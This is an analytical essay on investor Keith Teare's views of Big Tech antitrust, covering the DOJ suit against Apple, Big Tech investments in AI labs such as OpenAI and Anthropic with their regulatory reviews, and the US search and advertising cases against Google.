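# Keith Teare on Big Tech concentration, antitrust and AI partnerships

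## Keith Teare and his case against antitrust, 2020 to early 2024

Keith Teare is an entrepreneur and investor who writes That Was The Week, a weekly newsletter on technology, startups and venture capital. Each issue pairs his own editorial with articles by other people, and he warns new readers that he entirely disagrees with some of them. He founded Archimedes Labs, the Palo Alto incubator where the technology news site TechCrunch began, and is founder and chief executive of SignalRank, which invests in startups. He discusses the newsletter each week on the podcast Keen On with its host, Andrew Keen, a broadcaster and the author of several sceptical books about the internet. Keen writes the episode notes, so much of the surviving record of Teare's opinions is in Keen's words. According to his biography on Keen On America, Keen is married to Google's vice-president for litigation, which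 is relevant when he and Teare discuss Google's court cases.

Teare has a financial stake in antitrust policy. Startup investors get paid when a company goes public or is bought, and several Archimedes companies were sold, including Around to Miro, Millicast to Dolby and M.dot to GoDaddy. The hosts of Capitalisn't, a Chicago Booth podcast, recall that private equity and venture capital investors blamed their inability to cash out on the policies of Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden. In *How Venture Capital's "Exit Strategy" Drives Tech Industry Concentration*, Lemley and McCreary (2020) put some of the blame for concentration on the investors themselves. Teare's own stake is indirect, because Miro, Dolby and GoDaddy are not among the giants he defends.

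### What the law forbids

American law allows a company to be a monopoly, but Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids monopolization. *Opinion* (Neals, 2025), a ruling by the federal judge in the government's case against Apple, gives the standard two-part test. The company must hold monopoly power in a defined market, and it must have gained or kept that power wilfully, "as distinguished from growth or development as a consequence of a superior product" or of business skill or luck. A phone maker may lawfully hold the whole market because everybody prefers its phone, but it breaks the law if it keeps that market by, for example, crippling software that would help customers switch to a rival.

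Telling the two apart requires a test, and for decades American courts have mostly used the consumer welfare standard, which judges conduct by its effect on consumers, mainly through price, output and quality. In 2017 Khan attacked the standard in a *Yale Law Journal* article, "Amazon's Antitrust Paradox", arguing that a test pegged to short-term prices is "unequipped to capture the architecture of market power in the modern economy". A platform can charge little or nothing while it uses its dominance in one market to gain dominance in another, or uses its control of data to keep newcomers out, and a test based on prices will not detect this. Her critics replied that she wanted to protect competitors at the expense of consumers.

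Mergers come under separate rules. The Sherman Act at first left a loophole that let a firm buy all the rivals it could not lawfully squeeze, as the Capitalisn't hosts describe in another Chicago Booth episode. Congress began to close it in 1914 with the Clayton Act, and the FTC and the Justice Department now review large acquisitions before they go through. Merger review is the part of antitrust that most directly affects investors hoping to sell a startup.

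A company that loses a monopolization case faces a structural remedy, a behavioural remedy, or a mixture of the two. A structural remedy makes the company sell off part of its business. A behavioural remedy leaves it whole but changes what it may do. In the Google search case, for instance, the court stopped Google from tying revenue-share payments to default status for more than a year at a time, as 9to5Mac reported. When politicians talk about breaking up Big Tech, they mean structural remedies.

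### "Don't Trust Antitrust"

In October 2020, a few weeks before the presidential election, House Democrats called for that. David Cicilline, who chaired the House antitrust subcommittee, accused the platforms of using their control of digital infrastructure to spot potential rivals. The podcast Future Hindsight quotes the accusation that they then "bought out, copied, or cut off their competitive threats".

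Teare answered with "Don't Trust Antitrust", an issue of the newsletter. Keen read long passages aloud on the show, and Literary Hub printed the exchange in *Are Antitrust Democrats Ignoring the Opportunities of Technology?*, so the wording is Teare's own.

Teare's case against antitrust rests on a long-term prediction that technology will automate most of what people now do by hand. The price of food, housing, clothing, transport and energy could then fall to zero, human labour would shrink to almost nothing, and everyone could choose how to spend their time. He sees large technology companies as "part of the path to that possibility". Eventually, he argues, private companies will no longer be necessary for progress, and the surplus will become "social, not individual". Until then, Teare wrote, we should support "the ability of capital and know-how to help us get there". In his view, attacking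 the big companies therefore delays these benefits. On air he said that the Democrats, whom he expected to win by a landslide, would spend their term trying to "knock down what's there" when they could be building on it.

This is an odd defence of big business, because Teare treats Google and Amazon as helping to build a world that will no longer need them. He does not argue here that either company deserves its position.

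Two of the steps are weak. Large companies can be part of the path without staying in one piece. Amazon's cloud business would still rent out computers if someone else owned its retail business, and in the passages Keen read, Teare doesn't explain why a split would slow automation. He could have argued that scale pays for research, which is often true, but according to the government's later complaint against Apple, the company spent more than twice as much on share buybacks and dividends as on research and development.

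Teare's argument is also weak in assuming that lower costs will lead to lower prices. A machine that halves the cost of making something will halve its price only if the maker fears that a rival will undercut it. Under the definition Neals uses, monopoly power is the power to control prices and exclude competition, so a company that has it can keep the saving. The free food and housing Teare describes therefore depend on competition at the last stage, or on some other way of passing on the gain. He says the surplus will become social but doesn't explain how.

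Maelle Gavet argued the opposing case in the episode, calling for the giants to be broken up. Literary Hub reports her conclusion without her reasons, but Cicilline's charge offers a possible one. If dominant platforms buy, copy or cut off whoever threatens them, they are slowing down some of the people who would do the automating. Teare had chosen a mocking picture for the issue in which, by his own account, Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Nancy Pelosi reach down a mountain to pull up a little startup. In the published exchange, he does not explain how the startup would succeed without help.

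### "DOJ - Shame on Us"

On 21 March 2024 the Justice Department (DOJ), fifteen states and the District of Columbia sued Apple. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First Amended Complaint* (2024), Apple held back five technologies that would have made it easier to switch from an iPhone: "super apps" that contain many small programs, cloud-streamed games, messaging apps, rival smartwatches and digital wallets. Someone who relies on a super app for daily tasks can quickly move them to an Android phone. Someone who plays streamed games has less need for an expensive processor. An Apple Watch pairs only with an iPhone, so an owner who switches has to give up the watch too.

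Teare titled that week's newsletter "DOJ - Shame on Us" and his editorial *Lawmakers Ignoring The Law*. The editorial opens with Khan's 2017 article. Teare argued that she wanted antitrust law reinterpreted, since "she cannot use current Law because her targets are not breaking it". He granted that her agency was not bringing the Apple case but thought the DOJ was "clearly on the same page". In his view, the department lacked a solid case and so was trying to "redefine the meaning of words", which he took as sufficient evidence that the complaint was political. He predicted that it would "fail before a judge and jury".

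He also reminded readers that in July 2023 he had argued that "Khan and Gensler Should be Fired", when Gary Gensler was head of the Securities and Exchange Commission. He added that the case for this was "now even more convincing". The text of the 2023 editorial has not turned up, so his reasons at the time remain unknown.

For the claim about redefined words, Teare relied on a long quotation from Jason Snell, who has written about Apple for thirty years. In *U.S. versus Apple*, Snell (2024) put Apple's share of the US smartphone market at about 60% and asked how that could be a monopoly. In his view, the government sought bigger numbers by counting revenue instead of phones and adding Samsung, which gave 90%, and by defining a narrower market of "performance smartphones", which gave Apple about 70%.

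The 90% figure does not do the work that Snell and Teare suppose. It appears in the complaint's background description of the industry, next to a figure of 94% for Apple, Samsung and Google together. Where the government argues that Apple has monopoly power, it uses Apple's share alone: above 70% of performance smartphones, by Apple's own estimate, and above 65% of all smartphones by revenue. Simple subtraction leaves Samsung with less than 25% of revenue and Google with about 4%. The 65% figure is missing from the passage Teare quoted, and it matters most to his argument, because it needs neither Samsung nor a special market. (This version of the complaint dates from June 2024, after he wrote. The changes that Neals lists are four more states and a claim under Tennessee law.)

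The narrower market is a more reasonable target. Apple's lawyers called it "an invented definition divorced from commercial reality". The government argues that entry-level phones belong outside it because they have plastic bodies and slower chips, often lack the antenna for tap-to-pay, and usually come with prepaid plans, and because Apple's own documents do not treat them as competitors of the iPhone. Whether this establishes a separate market is a question of fact. But defining markets by quality is an old practice. Neals cites decisions that accepted championship boxing as distinct from other boxing in 1959, and expensive sporting goods as distinct from cheap ones in 1962.

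Teare is right that being a monopoly is no crime, which many people who write about these cases get wrong. But he describes the Apple suit, which is civil, in criminal terms. In the editorial, he writes of judging "criminality" and calls the complaint "a political, not a criminal, decision". The statute partly excuses this, since Section 2 makes monopolization a felony with up to ten years in prison. However, the plaintiffs told the court in September 2026 that the suit "seeks injunctive relief only", according to MLex's *Delays in Apple monopolization suit an 'acute concern,' US DOJ, states say* (2026). Nobody at Apple risks prison, the government does not have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, and a judge normally decides a suit for an injunction alone without a jury.

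Khan also has less to do with the case than the editorial suggests. The complaint alleges harms that count under the consumer welfare standard: inflated prices for buying and using an iPhone, worse text messaging, and useful products that never reached the market. A court could therefore accept the whole complaint and still reject the argument in Khan's article.

### The Apple case since 2024

On 30 June 2025, Neals denied Apple's request to dismiss the suit. On market share, he followed the federal appeals court for his region, which infers monopoly power from a share "significantly greater" than 55%. Trial courts there have accepted 60% or more. Apple had argued that the Supreme Court never found monopoly power below 75%. Under the standard Neals applied, 65% of the whole smartphone market was enough for the case to proceed, as was 70% of the narrower market. He left Apple's argument that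 Samsung and Google remain powerful competitors for a later stage, when there is evidence to weigh.

Apple's best argument, which Teare had not made, was that businesses may generally choose whom they deal with. The Supreme Court has explained that even a monopolist keeps much of that freedom, because a firm forced to share what it built has less reason to build and because judges make poor central planners. This reasoning is close to Teare's own thinking. Neals held that the doctrine did not apply because the government was complaining about restrictions on developers and users, not about a refusal to deal with rival phone makers. *Judge Allows Justice Department's iPhone Monopolization Suit to Proceed* (2025), by the law firm Mintz, explains that he also left Apple's security and privacy defence of its design choices for a later stage.

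In a ruling of this kind, the judge must assume the government's factual claims are true and decide whether they would plausibly amount to a violation, so the ruling proves nothing against Apple. But Teare had said that the law provided no solid case, and the first judge to consider that narrower question disagreed with him.

Later events give mixed support to his charge that the suit was political. Snell also saw a political element and noted that most of the states behind the suit leaned Democratic. Yet the Trump administration inherited the case and continued it, and Mintz quotes its antitrust chief, Gail Slater, celebrating the ruling as a "SECOND WIN". By July 2026, however, Apple had made several offers that year and early settlement talks were under way, according to Claims Journal's *Apple in Early Settlement Talks With DOJ Over Antitrust Case* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story.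 The story described the official then overseeing antitrust at the department as keen on settlements in general. In October, AppleInsider's *Vocal developers dismayed at DOJ considering antitrust settlement with Apple* (2026) reported that Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, feared a deal that would change nothing in the App Store.

The government's lawsuit against Apple has not reached a verdict, so Teare's prediction cannot yet be tested. The 2025 timetable pointed to a possible trial in 2027, but in July 2026 there was still no trial date. Mendes (2026), in *Apple and DOJ at impasse over document cutoff in antitrust lawsuit*, reported that on 21 October the two sides told the court they could not agree on how recent the documents Apple hands over must be. Apple has meanwhile made concessions on much of what the government complained about. It now runs a mini-apps programme, supports the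 RCS messaging standard that Android phones use, allows cloud-streaming apps and has opened the iPhone's payment chip to other companies. MacRumors, in *Apple and DOJ Hold Early Settlement Talks in iPhone Antitrust Case* (2026), judged that these changes weakened the government's position. European regulation may have prompted the changes as much as the lawsuit did.

Further down the post that Teare quoted, Snell had predicted something like this, a drawn-out process that would end with Apple changing some of its policies, a few of them substantially. He also wrote, in a passage Teare left out, that Apple was so powerful that only the threat of government intervention would make it change.

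His forecast could still prove right, because Neals has not decided whether to measure market share by phones sold or by revenue. In late November 2026, MacRumors put the iPhone at 57% of the US smartphone market. If that is a share of phones sold, and the court uses that measure, Apple would be barely above the 55% that the appeals court expects a monopolist to exceed by a significant margin. The government would then have to rely on its "performance smartphones" market.

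### Rivalry, scale or innovation

Teare's politics are hard to classify. Melamed (2020), in *Antitrust Law and Its Critics*, describes a conservative camp that thinks antitrust law is basically fine and market concentration is mostly temporary. The Apple editorial fits that camp fairly well. The 2020 editorial does not, because in it Teare looks forward to the end of the private company, which few conservatives do. Introducing an episode in March 2024, Keen wrote that Teare believes in a "progressive arc of history away from the power of government", though this is Keen's own teasing summary.

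Nearly everything Teare praises in his own voice is new. In an April 2024 editorial he took up the phrase "productive forces", which he traced to Hegel and Marx, and wrote that all progress requires people to invent ways of saving time. In May he defended an Apple advertisement in which a giant press crushes a piano, a guitar and pots of paint into an iPad. "The past must be crushed to release new freedom and creativity", he wrote. Apple was already dominant in its market, but Teare was praising the replacement of the old more than the company itself.

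Teare is "pro-competition" if competition means better products replacing worse ones, but the label fits poorly if it means keeping several rivals in the market, as antitrust enforcers try to do. He values scale as a means to an end. In these editorials he shows little worry that a company that grew big by displacing older ones might not want to be displaced itself.

Teare could answer that it will have no choice. He recommended Hardcore Software's *216. United States v. Apple (Complaint)*, an essay in which Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, draws on his experience to make this point. Microsoft had 90% or more of the PC market, far more than Apple has of phones, yet the winners of the internet were "a whole new generation of companies". On this view, dominance in technology is fragile and the government need only wait. The Justice Department draws the opposite lesson from Microsoft's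 history. Its complaint argues that Apple's revival began with the iPod, which took off once its software ran on Windows, and that Microsoft could not block that software because an antitrust case had restrained it. Snell doubted that account, calling it "a pretty big hypothetical".

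## The partnerships between Big Tech and AI labs, 2023 and 2024

In Sinofsky's history of the internet, a new generation of companies succeeded despite Microsoft's hold on the PC. In generative AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the new companies took investment from the established ones. By January 2025, FTC staff counted more than $20 billion that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had invested in the labs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. The three companies formed AI partnerships instead of buying labs outright. In these partnerships, a large company gives a lab money or computing power in return for equity, revenue, cloud business or access to models.

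### How the deals worked

A lab needs many specialised chips to train a large model, and few young companies can afford them. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out such chips through their cloud businesses, so each could offer a lab both cash and chips to rent with it.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, made a second investment in 2021, and invested another $10 billion in January 2023. Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic between September 2023 and March 2024, and announced another $4 billion in November 2024. Google invested $550 million in Anthropic in 2023 and agreed to add up to $2 billion.

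The table gives the terms at the end of 2024. The totals come from the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Most of the terms come from three decisions by Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA): *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) and *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024).

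| | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $13.75 billion | $8 billion | $2.55 billion |
| What the investor holds | A capped share of profits | Notes convertible into non-voting shares (first $4 billion) | Non-voting shares and convertible notes |
| Cloud supply | Exclusive | Non-exclusive, with Amazon as main supplier | Non-exclusive |
| Access to models | Exclusive licence, with exceptions | Non-exclusive licence, and sale through Amazon's cloud | Non-exclusive sale through Google's cloud |
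| Say in management | No director; a non-voting observer from December 2023 to July 2024 | Right to consult and advise | No director; right to consult and advise |

Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, but OpenAI kept the same rights, so both companies could sell it. The licence did not cover artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defined as AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. The cap on Microsoft's profit from OpenAI was reportedly $92 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI.

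FTC staff found that the partnerships required the labs to spend a large part of each investment on the investor's own cloud, which the staff called "circular spending". In a hypothetical case, a cloud company invests $4 billion and the lab must spend $3 billion of it on that company's servers. The investor gets a $4 billion stake for $1 billion plus the cost of running the servers, and it also books $3 billion in cloud sales, whereas a venture fund that invested $4 billion would get only the stake.

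In March 2024 Microsoft took a different approach with Inflection, the lab behind the chatbot Pi. It hired almost the whole team, including co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and took a non-exclusive licence to the technology, according to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*. Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break*, quoting the New York Times, put the price at $650 million or more. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept that June, and Google made one with Character.AI in August.

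The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2025) called such license-and-hire deals "an end-run around competition regulators". He wrote that they leave behind a shell with "startled investors, confused customers" and employees whose stock options may suddenly be worthless. He thought the deals also bypassed the usual rules on which of a startup's backers are paid first. They are therefore a riskier way for a startup investor such as Teare to cash out than an ordinary sale.

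### From the OpenAI crisis to GPT-4o

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without warning Microsoft. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired him. A large majority of the company's staff threatened to follow him, and Microsoft promised jobs to all OpenAI staff. By the evening of 21 November Altman was set to return under a largely new board. Microsoft had no vote on the old board, but its job offer stood and, according to a New Yorker account that Naked Capitalism quotes, it had not yet handed over billions of dollars it had pledged.

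Keen summed up that week's episode of Keen On America in one sentence, which says that Teare discusses the "capitalism versus anti-capitalist fight" that the crisis had set off. Keen did not quote Teare or record which side he took, so the summary does not establish whether Teare saw the nonprofit's board as the anti-capitalists. It also does not mention that the most influential capitalist was an incumbent that already dominated older markets, a fact that would soon interest regulators.

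The Inflection deal came the same week as the government's suit against Apple. In his notes for Keen On America, Keen concluded that Big Tech now resembled Big Pharma or Big Oil and that "the glory days of the tech start-up are probably over". He wrote that Teare still saw hope for startups without billions from Elon Musk or a Saudi prince, but did not give Teare's reasons. Both men had a low opinion of the Apple suit, but Teare thought Apple had broken no law, while Keen thought Big Tech companies had become powerful enough to "mostly elude the state".

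In April 2024, in an issue of That Was The Week titled "When is a Bubble Not a Bubble?", Teare looked at the first quarter's venture capital figures and saw no bubble. "Only Amazon's multi-billion dollar investment in Anthropic stands out", he wrote, before turning to China's economic plans. He was asking whether investors were being irrational, and did not discuss whether Amazon was gaining influence over Anthropic. But the deal was unusual for a venture investment because Amazon was also Anthropic's main cloud supplier and could expect to get some of the money back.

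In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images as well as text, the same week Google announced new AI products. In his editorial *Eyes, Ears, Hands, and Mouth* (2024), Teare agreed with the technology writer Om Malik that OpenAI had won the "high-stakes battle" between the two companies. He was impressed that the model could take input from any smartphone's camera and microphone, and that consumers would get it free.

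Teare thought that the revenue OpenAI could make from business users made the free version possible. In 2024 OpenAI took in about $3.5 billion, according to the CMA, but lost about $5 billion, according to Naked Capitalism. Investors covered the loss, and the largest was Microsoft. OpenAI had therefore relied partly on another incumbent's money to beat Google with a better product.

### "Checkmate!"

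In June 2024 Apple announced that it would build OpenAI's technology into its phones, tablets and computers through Siri, its voice assistant. Microsoft had already put OpenAI's models into its own products. In his editorial of 15 June, *Checkmate!* (2024), Teare declared OpenAI the winner. "By locking up Microsoft and Apple, it has effectively locked out Google", he wrote, though he added "at least for now". He argued that Google would be the only large user of its Gemini models, and that few people would prefer Gemini to OpenAI.

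In his notes for Keen On America, Keen described an isolated Google facing what he, not Teare, called an "OpenAI-Microsoft-Apple axis". He was "less convinced" that the game was over because he thought it had "barely begun". Keen, whose wife works for Google, doubted that any multi-trillion-dollar company could claim victory yet.

Teare believes that startups can beat incumbents, and OpenAI was doing so through alliances with two of them, Microsoft and Apple. He describes this in terms of a closing market, with rivals locked up and locked out, but he attributes it to merit. In his account, OpenAI was "far ahead in features and capabilities", so Microsoft and Apple gained by carrying it and Google suffered for having a worse product. He seems to regard the lockout as the reward for winning the competition, and he shows no concern about it when discussing the deals.

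Teare uses quality to explain why OpenAI won and access to customers to explain why Google can't recover. He doesn't consider what would happen to a new startup with a better model than OpenAI's but no place on the iPhone or in Windows. If quality decides who wins, OpenAI's lead lasts only until somebody builds something better, and "checkmate" is the wrong word. If access decides, Apple and Microsoft can pick the winner, and the incumbents keep the power that new technology was supposed to take from them.

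There is some evidence that OpenAI was winning as an independent company. Microsoft told the CMA in July 2024 that the Apple deal showed OpenAI was independent, and it is hard to imagine a lab controlled by Microsoft making such a deal with one of Microsoft's biggest rivals. But Microsoft had an interest in saying so, since the CMA was investigating whether it controlled OpenAI.

Teare also warned Microsoft, which was developing competing AI products, not to "bite the hand that feeds you". The warning gets the dependence largely backwards, because Microsoft was supplying OpenAI with both money and computers. OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft could not even materially influence it. It later gave the regulator examples of how Microsoft had used its potential means of influence, although the CMA removed the details from the published decision. But Teare was right to expect trouble.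 By October 2024 the New York Times was reporting that the partnership was fraying and that Microsoft had begun to hedge its bet, as Naked Capitalism recounts.

The claim that Google was locked out is the weakest part of the editorial. Google could reach people through its own products, including Android and its search engine. A month before the editorial, Teare's newsletter had carried an article about Google Search showing AI-generated answers to millions of users by default. Google also owned part of Anthropic and sold Anthropic's models through its cloud. No comment by Teare on that stake has turned up. He was wise to qualify his claim with "at least for now", because by around the end of 2025 Naked Capitalism was describing Gemini as taking market share from ChatGPT.

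### One company for the whole AI stack

In his notes on two later episodes, Keen describes a future in which a single AI company controls the whole AI stack, from chips and data centres to models and applications. The first episode discusses news of a $6.5 billion funding round for OpenAI, which dates it to about September or October 2024. Keen asked in Keen On America whether companies like OpenAI might end "economic competition itself". He suggested that nobody would need separate apps and that people might become nostalgic for the days when Apple and Google ran the two main app stores.

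The second episode is undated, but the wording of Teare's biography suggests June 2024 or later. Keen compared earlier technology booms to building a house, with different companies laying the foundations, putting up the frame and furnishing it, and warned that OpenAI or Anthropic might now do all of it. He attributed this warning to both himself and Teare without saying who had argued what. "Even Keith, the eternal tech optimist, seems a little nervous", he wrote in Keen On America. This is the closest Teare comes to worrying about concentration in the surviving record of these two years, and it is only Keen's impression of his mood.

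Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was close to owning the whole stack at the time. Both made models and applications but relied on other companies for chips and data centres. FTC staff described Google, Amazon and Microsoft as active at every layer. Google designed its own AI chips, ran a large cloud, built Gemini and put it into search. In 2024 Google, which Teare had just described as being in checkmate, was much closer to owning the whole stack than OpenAI, which he had declared the winner. OpenAI was trying to catch up, and in January 2025 it announced Stargate, a joint venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX that planned to begin by spending $100 billion on computing infrastructure.

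Teare's May editorial contains a small piece of evidence against the one-company future. He had asked ChatGPT to chart SignalRank's index against the stock market. ChatGPT lacked the NASDAQ figures, so he got them from Claude and gave them to ChatGPT, which completed the chart. A company can't easily lock in customers who switch between products so readily.

### How a deal escapes merger review

The US Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the government before certain large acquisitions. The requirement mostly covers purchases of voting shares or assets, so non-voting shares, convertible loans and job offers can fall outside it. The FTC found in 2021 that the five largest technology companies had completed 616 deals over about a decade that they did not have to report, including 94 above the size threshold. The government can still challenge an unreported deal if it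 learns of it.

The British process is easier to follow, because the CMA published its reasoning for each deal. Before it can ask whether a deal harms competition, the deal must pass three tests:

1. The two businesses have stopped being distinct. The lowest level of control that counts is "material influence" over the other company's policy.
2. The target's UK turnover is above a threshold, then £70 million, or the two companies together supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK.
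3. No more than four months have passed since the merger took place or the important facts came out, whichever was later.

Amazon's investment in Anthropic failed the second test. Anthropic's British turnover was too low, and the CMA found no product for which the two companies had a combined 25% share of supply, so it never decided whether Amazon had material influence. Google's investment failed the first test, because the CMA found that Google had no votes and no director, and that its consultation rights were much like those of other investors. In May 2024, the CMA's *Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry* (2024) found that Microsoft's deal with the French lab Mistral did not qualify for review.

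Microsoft acknowledged that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The CMA had not investigated then because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI sold nothing in Britain, and the time limit for doing so had since passed. When Microsoft told the CMA about the new agreement in February 2023, the CMA declined to investigate because Microsoft's influence was not new. There would be a new merger only if Microsoft went from influencing OpenAI's policy to controlling it.

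Altman's return in November 2023 looked like it might be such a move, and the CMA opened an investigation that December. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" but not control, partly because Microsoft had loosened its exclusive hold on OpenAI's computing two months earlier. An investor can evidently avoid review by gaining influence over a lab while it is small and building on it gradually, though nothing suggests that Microsoft planned this. The CMA stressed that it had found only that it had no power to review the partnership as a merger, and that this did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

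The Inflection deal was the only one the CMA counted as a merger, even though Microsoft had not bought the company. The CMA reasoned that AI technology soon becomes obsolete without people to develop it, so a team and its know-how can amount to a business. It counted ChatGPT among Microsoft's products and found that, with Inflection's Pi included, Microsoft's share of British visits to chatbots was above 25%. It cleared the deal in September 2024 because Pi had few users and its competitors did not see it as much of a threat. Evans suspected that British and EU regulators would find it easier than American ones to look past the form of such deals, as the CMA had already done with Inflection.

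### What the regulators feared

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. It used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. That July the heads of the American, British and EU competition authorities issued the *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024). They accepted that some partnerships might do no harm, but feared that large firms could use others to "undermine or coopt competitive threats" and to avoid merger enforcement.

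FTC staff published their findings in January 2025 and described three ways the partnerships could harm competition. A cloud company might reserve scarce chips for its partner and limit what other labs could get. A lab might find it hard to leave its partner because its contract commits its spending there and its engineers have adapted their software to that company's chips. And a cloud company that can see its partner's finances, customer usage and development methods might use that information to build a competing product. This was a practical concern because all three cloud companies were developing their own AI models.

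The FTC staff had found contract terms that made these harms possible. They did not report that the harms had happened or assess whether anyone had broken the law. Khan put it more strongly in the FTC announcement, saying the report showed how such deals could make it hard to switch partners, keep startups from getting what they need to build AI, and expose confidential information. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported the report only in part and emphasised what AI could do for innovation and economic growth. He replaced Khan as chair three days later.

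Teare invests in the kind of startups that Khan said she wanted to protect. He is not known to have commented on the FTC's inquiry, the joint statement or the CMA's decisions. In March 2024 he attacked Khan over her reading of antitrust law and the Apple suit, but that is not evidence of what he thought of her inquiry into the partnerships.

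## The US cases against Google, 2024 to 2026

The regulators who studied the AI partnerships accused no one of breaking the law, but federal judges found that Google had done so in two cases about its older businesses, search and advertising. Both judges then refused to break up the company, partly because of the rise of AI. The cases therefore test the idea, behind much of Teare's commentary on them, that technology constrains a monopolist before the law can.

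### The search verdict

The Justice Department's search case, which began in 2020, was about Google's payments to Apple and other companies. Google gave them a share of its advertising revenue, and in return they made Google the default search engine, the one people use unless they change a setting. Many people never change it. A rival that no company makes the default gets fewer searches, so it learns less about which results people want and improves more slowly. Phone makers then have even less reason to choose it.

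In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government, but accepts in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (2026) that Google first captured the market by building a better search engine. Winning a market that way is lawful under the two-part test for monopolization, but Google lost because of what it did to keep its monopoly.

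The government wanted Google to sell its web browser, Chrome. In one week of October 2024, talk of a breakup dominated the technology news, and current and former Google researchers won Nobel prizes in chemistry and physics. Teare and Keen discussed why Google had failed to present itself as the driver of American innovation. According to Keen's notes for Keen On America, Teare suggested that OpenAI had taken over that role. Teare also thought that Google was getting its messaging wrong and might consider hiring Chris Lehane, a political strategist who was already working for Sam Altman. Keen discloses in the notes that his spouse is a litigation executive at Google.

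In Keen's paraphrase, Teare treats the threat of a breakup as an image problem. Mehta had ruled against Google two months earlier, and better publicity would not have changed his finding. But Teare's mention of OpenAI proved relevant. Eleven months later, ChatGPT's success probably helped Google in Mehta's court more than any strategist could have.

### The advertising verdict and "government overreach"

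When someone opens a news article, a chain of software sells the advertising space while the page loads. The publisher's ad server offers the space, an exchange holds an auction, and advertisers bid through buying tools. Google owned a major product at each step: the ad server DFP, the exchange AdX and the buying tool AdWords. The Justice Department and several states sued Google in January 2023. The department alleged in a release that Google had used acquisitions and auction manipulation to undermine competition for more than 15 years.

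On 17 April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in Virginia that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for ad servers and ad exchanges, and had unlawfully tied its own server and exchange together. Google held 91% of the ad server market, according to PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead*. The government failed to prove its claim about the third market in the case, for the networks that advertisers use. Lee-Anne Mulholland, Google's vice-president for regulatory affairs, said that the company had won half the case and would appeal the other half.

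In that week's newsletter Teare asked whether Google and Facebook were finished. According to the notes for Keen On America, he called the cases against Google and Meta "government overreach" and found it "shocking" that they concerned actions from a decade ago. "Nobody can accuse the government of being fast", he said. In the same notes, Keen describes the two companies as victims of a "legal witch hunt".

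The criticism that antitrust enforcement is slow is much stronger than the criticism that it overreaches. The advertising case took more than three and a half years to get from complaint to remedy, and the search case is still on appeal six years after it began. Those delays are a reason to want faster courts, but they don't show that the government was wrong to sue. Google lost under the Sherman Act, the old statute that Teare had accused Lina Khan of wanting to reinterpret. Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp dated from 2012 and 2014, but Google's tie between its ad server and its exchange was a current practice that the court still had to undo.

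The FTC lost its case against Meta over those two purchases and has asked a federal appeals court to revive it. In August 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce urged the court to refuse, as reported in Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*.

Teare's more interesting argument was that changes in technology threatened these companies' existence, whatever the courts did. According to the notes, he said that Google's core pay-per-click business was shrinking in use and in revenue per click, and that ads do not fit neatly into AI answers. Keen went further, writing that AI was the only thing in Big Tech that mattered in 2025 and that breaking up "half-archaic companies" would make little difference to the race to control it.

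### Two refusals to break Google up

On 2 September 2025 Mehta ruled on remedies in the search case and refused to make Google sell Chrome. He banned exclusive deals for distributing the search engine but let Google keep paying to be the default, as long as the payments don't enforce exclusivity.

Mehta also tried to reduce the advantage Google had gained from years of exclusive deals. According to Digiday, qualified competitors get access to some of Google's search index and its data on how people use the results. They can also get Google's search results and text advertisements on standard commercial terms, which lets a small search engine offer decent results while it builds its own. A five-member technical committee monitors compliance for six years. The consultancy FGS Global explains in its *Antitrust Alert* that the remedies go beyond banning the bad conduct because a ban alone is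 not enough to restore competition in a market where size improves the product.

AI influenced the decision both in Google's favour and against it. "The emergence of GenAI [generative AI] changed the course of this case", Mehta wrote, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*. Chatbots gave people another way to look things up, so a market that had seemed closed might be opening without a breakup. But Mehta also wrote that Google "cannot use the same anticompetitive playbook for its GenAI products", and his limits on contracts cover its AI apps as well as its search engine. Google therefore can't pay a phone maker to carry Gemini and shut out other chatbots. Keen's objection that the government was fighting an old war doesn't account for these limits.

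The two sides disagreed about what the opinion meant and submitted competing drafts. Mehta issued the final judgment on 5 December 2025, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*.

In the advertising case, the government asked for more. Among other things, it wanted Google to sell AdX and publish the code that decides the final auction in DFP, both within twelve months. It also wanted Google to put half its revenue from the two products into a fund to help publishers switch to other systems. The restrictions would have lasted fifteen years.

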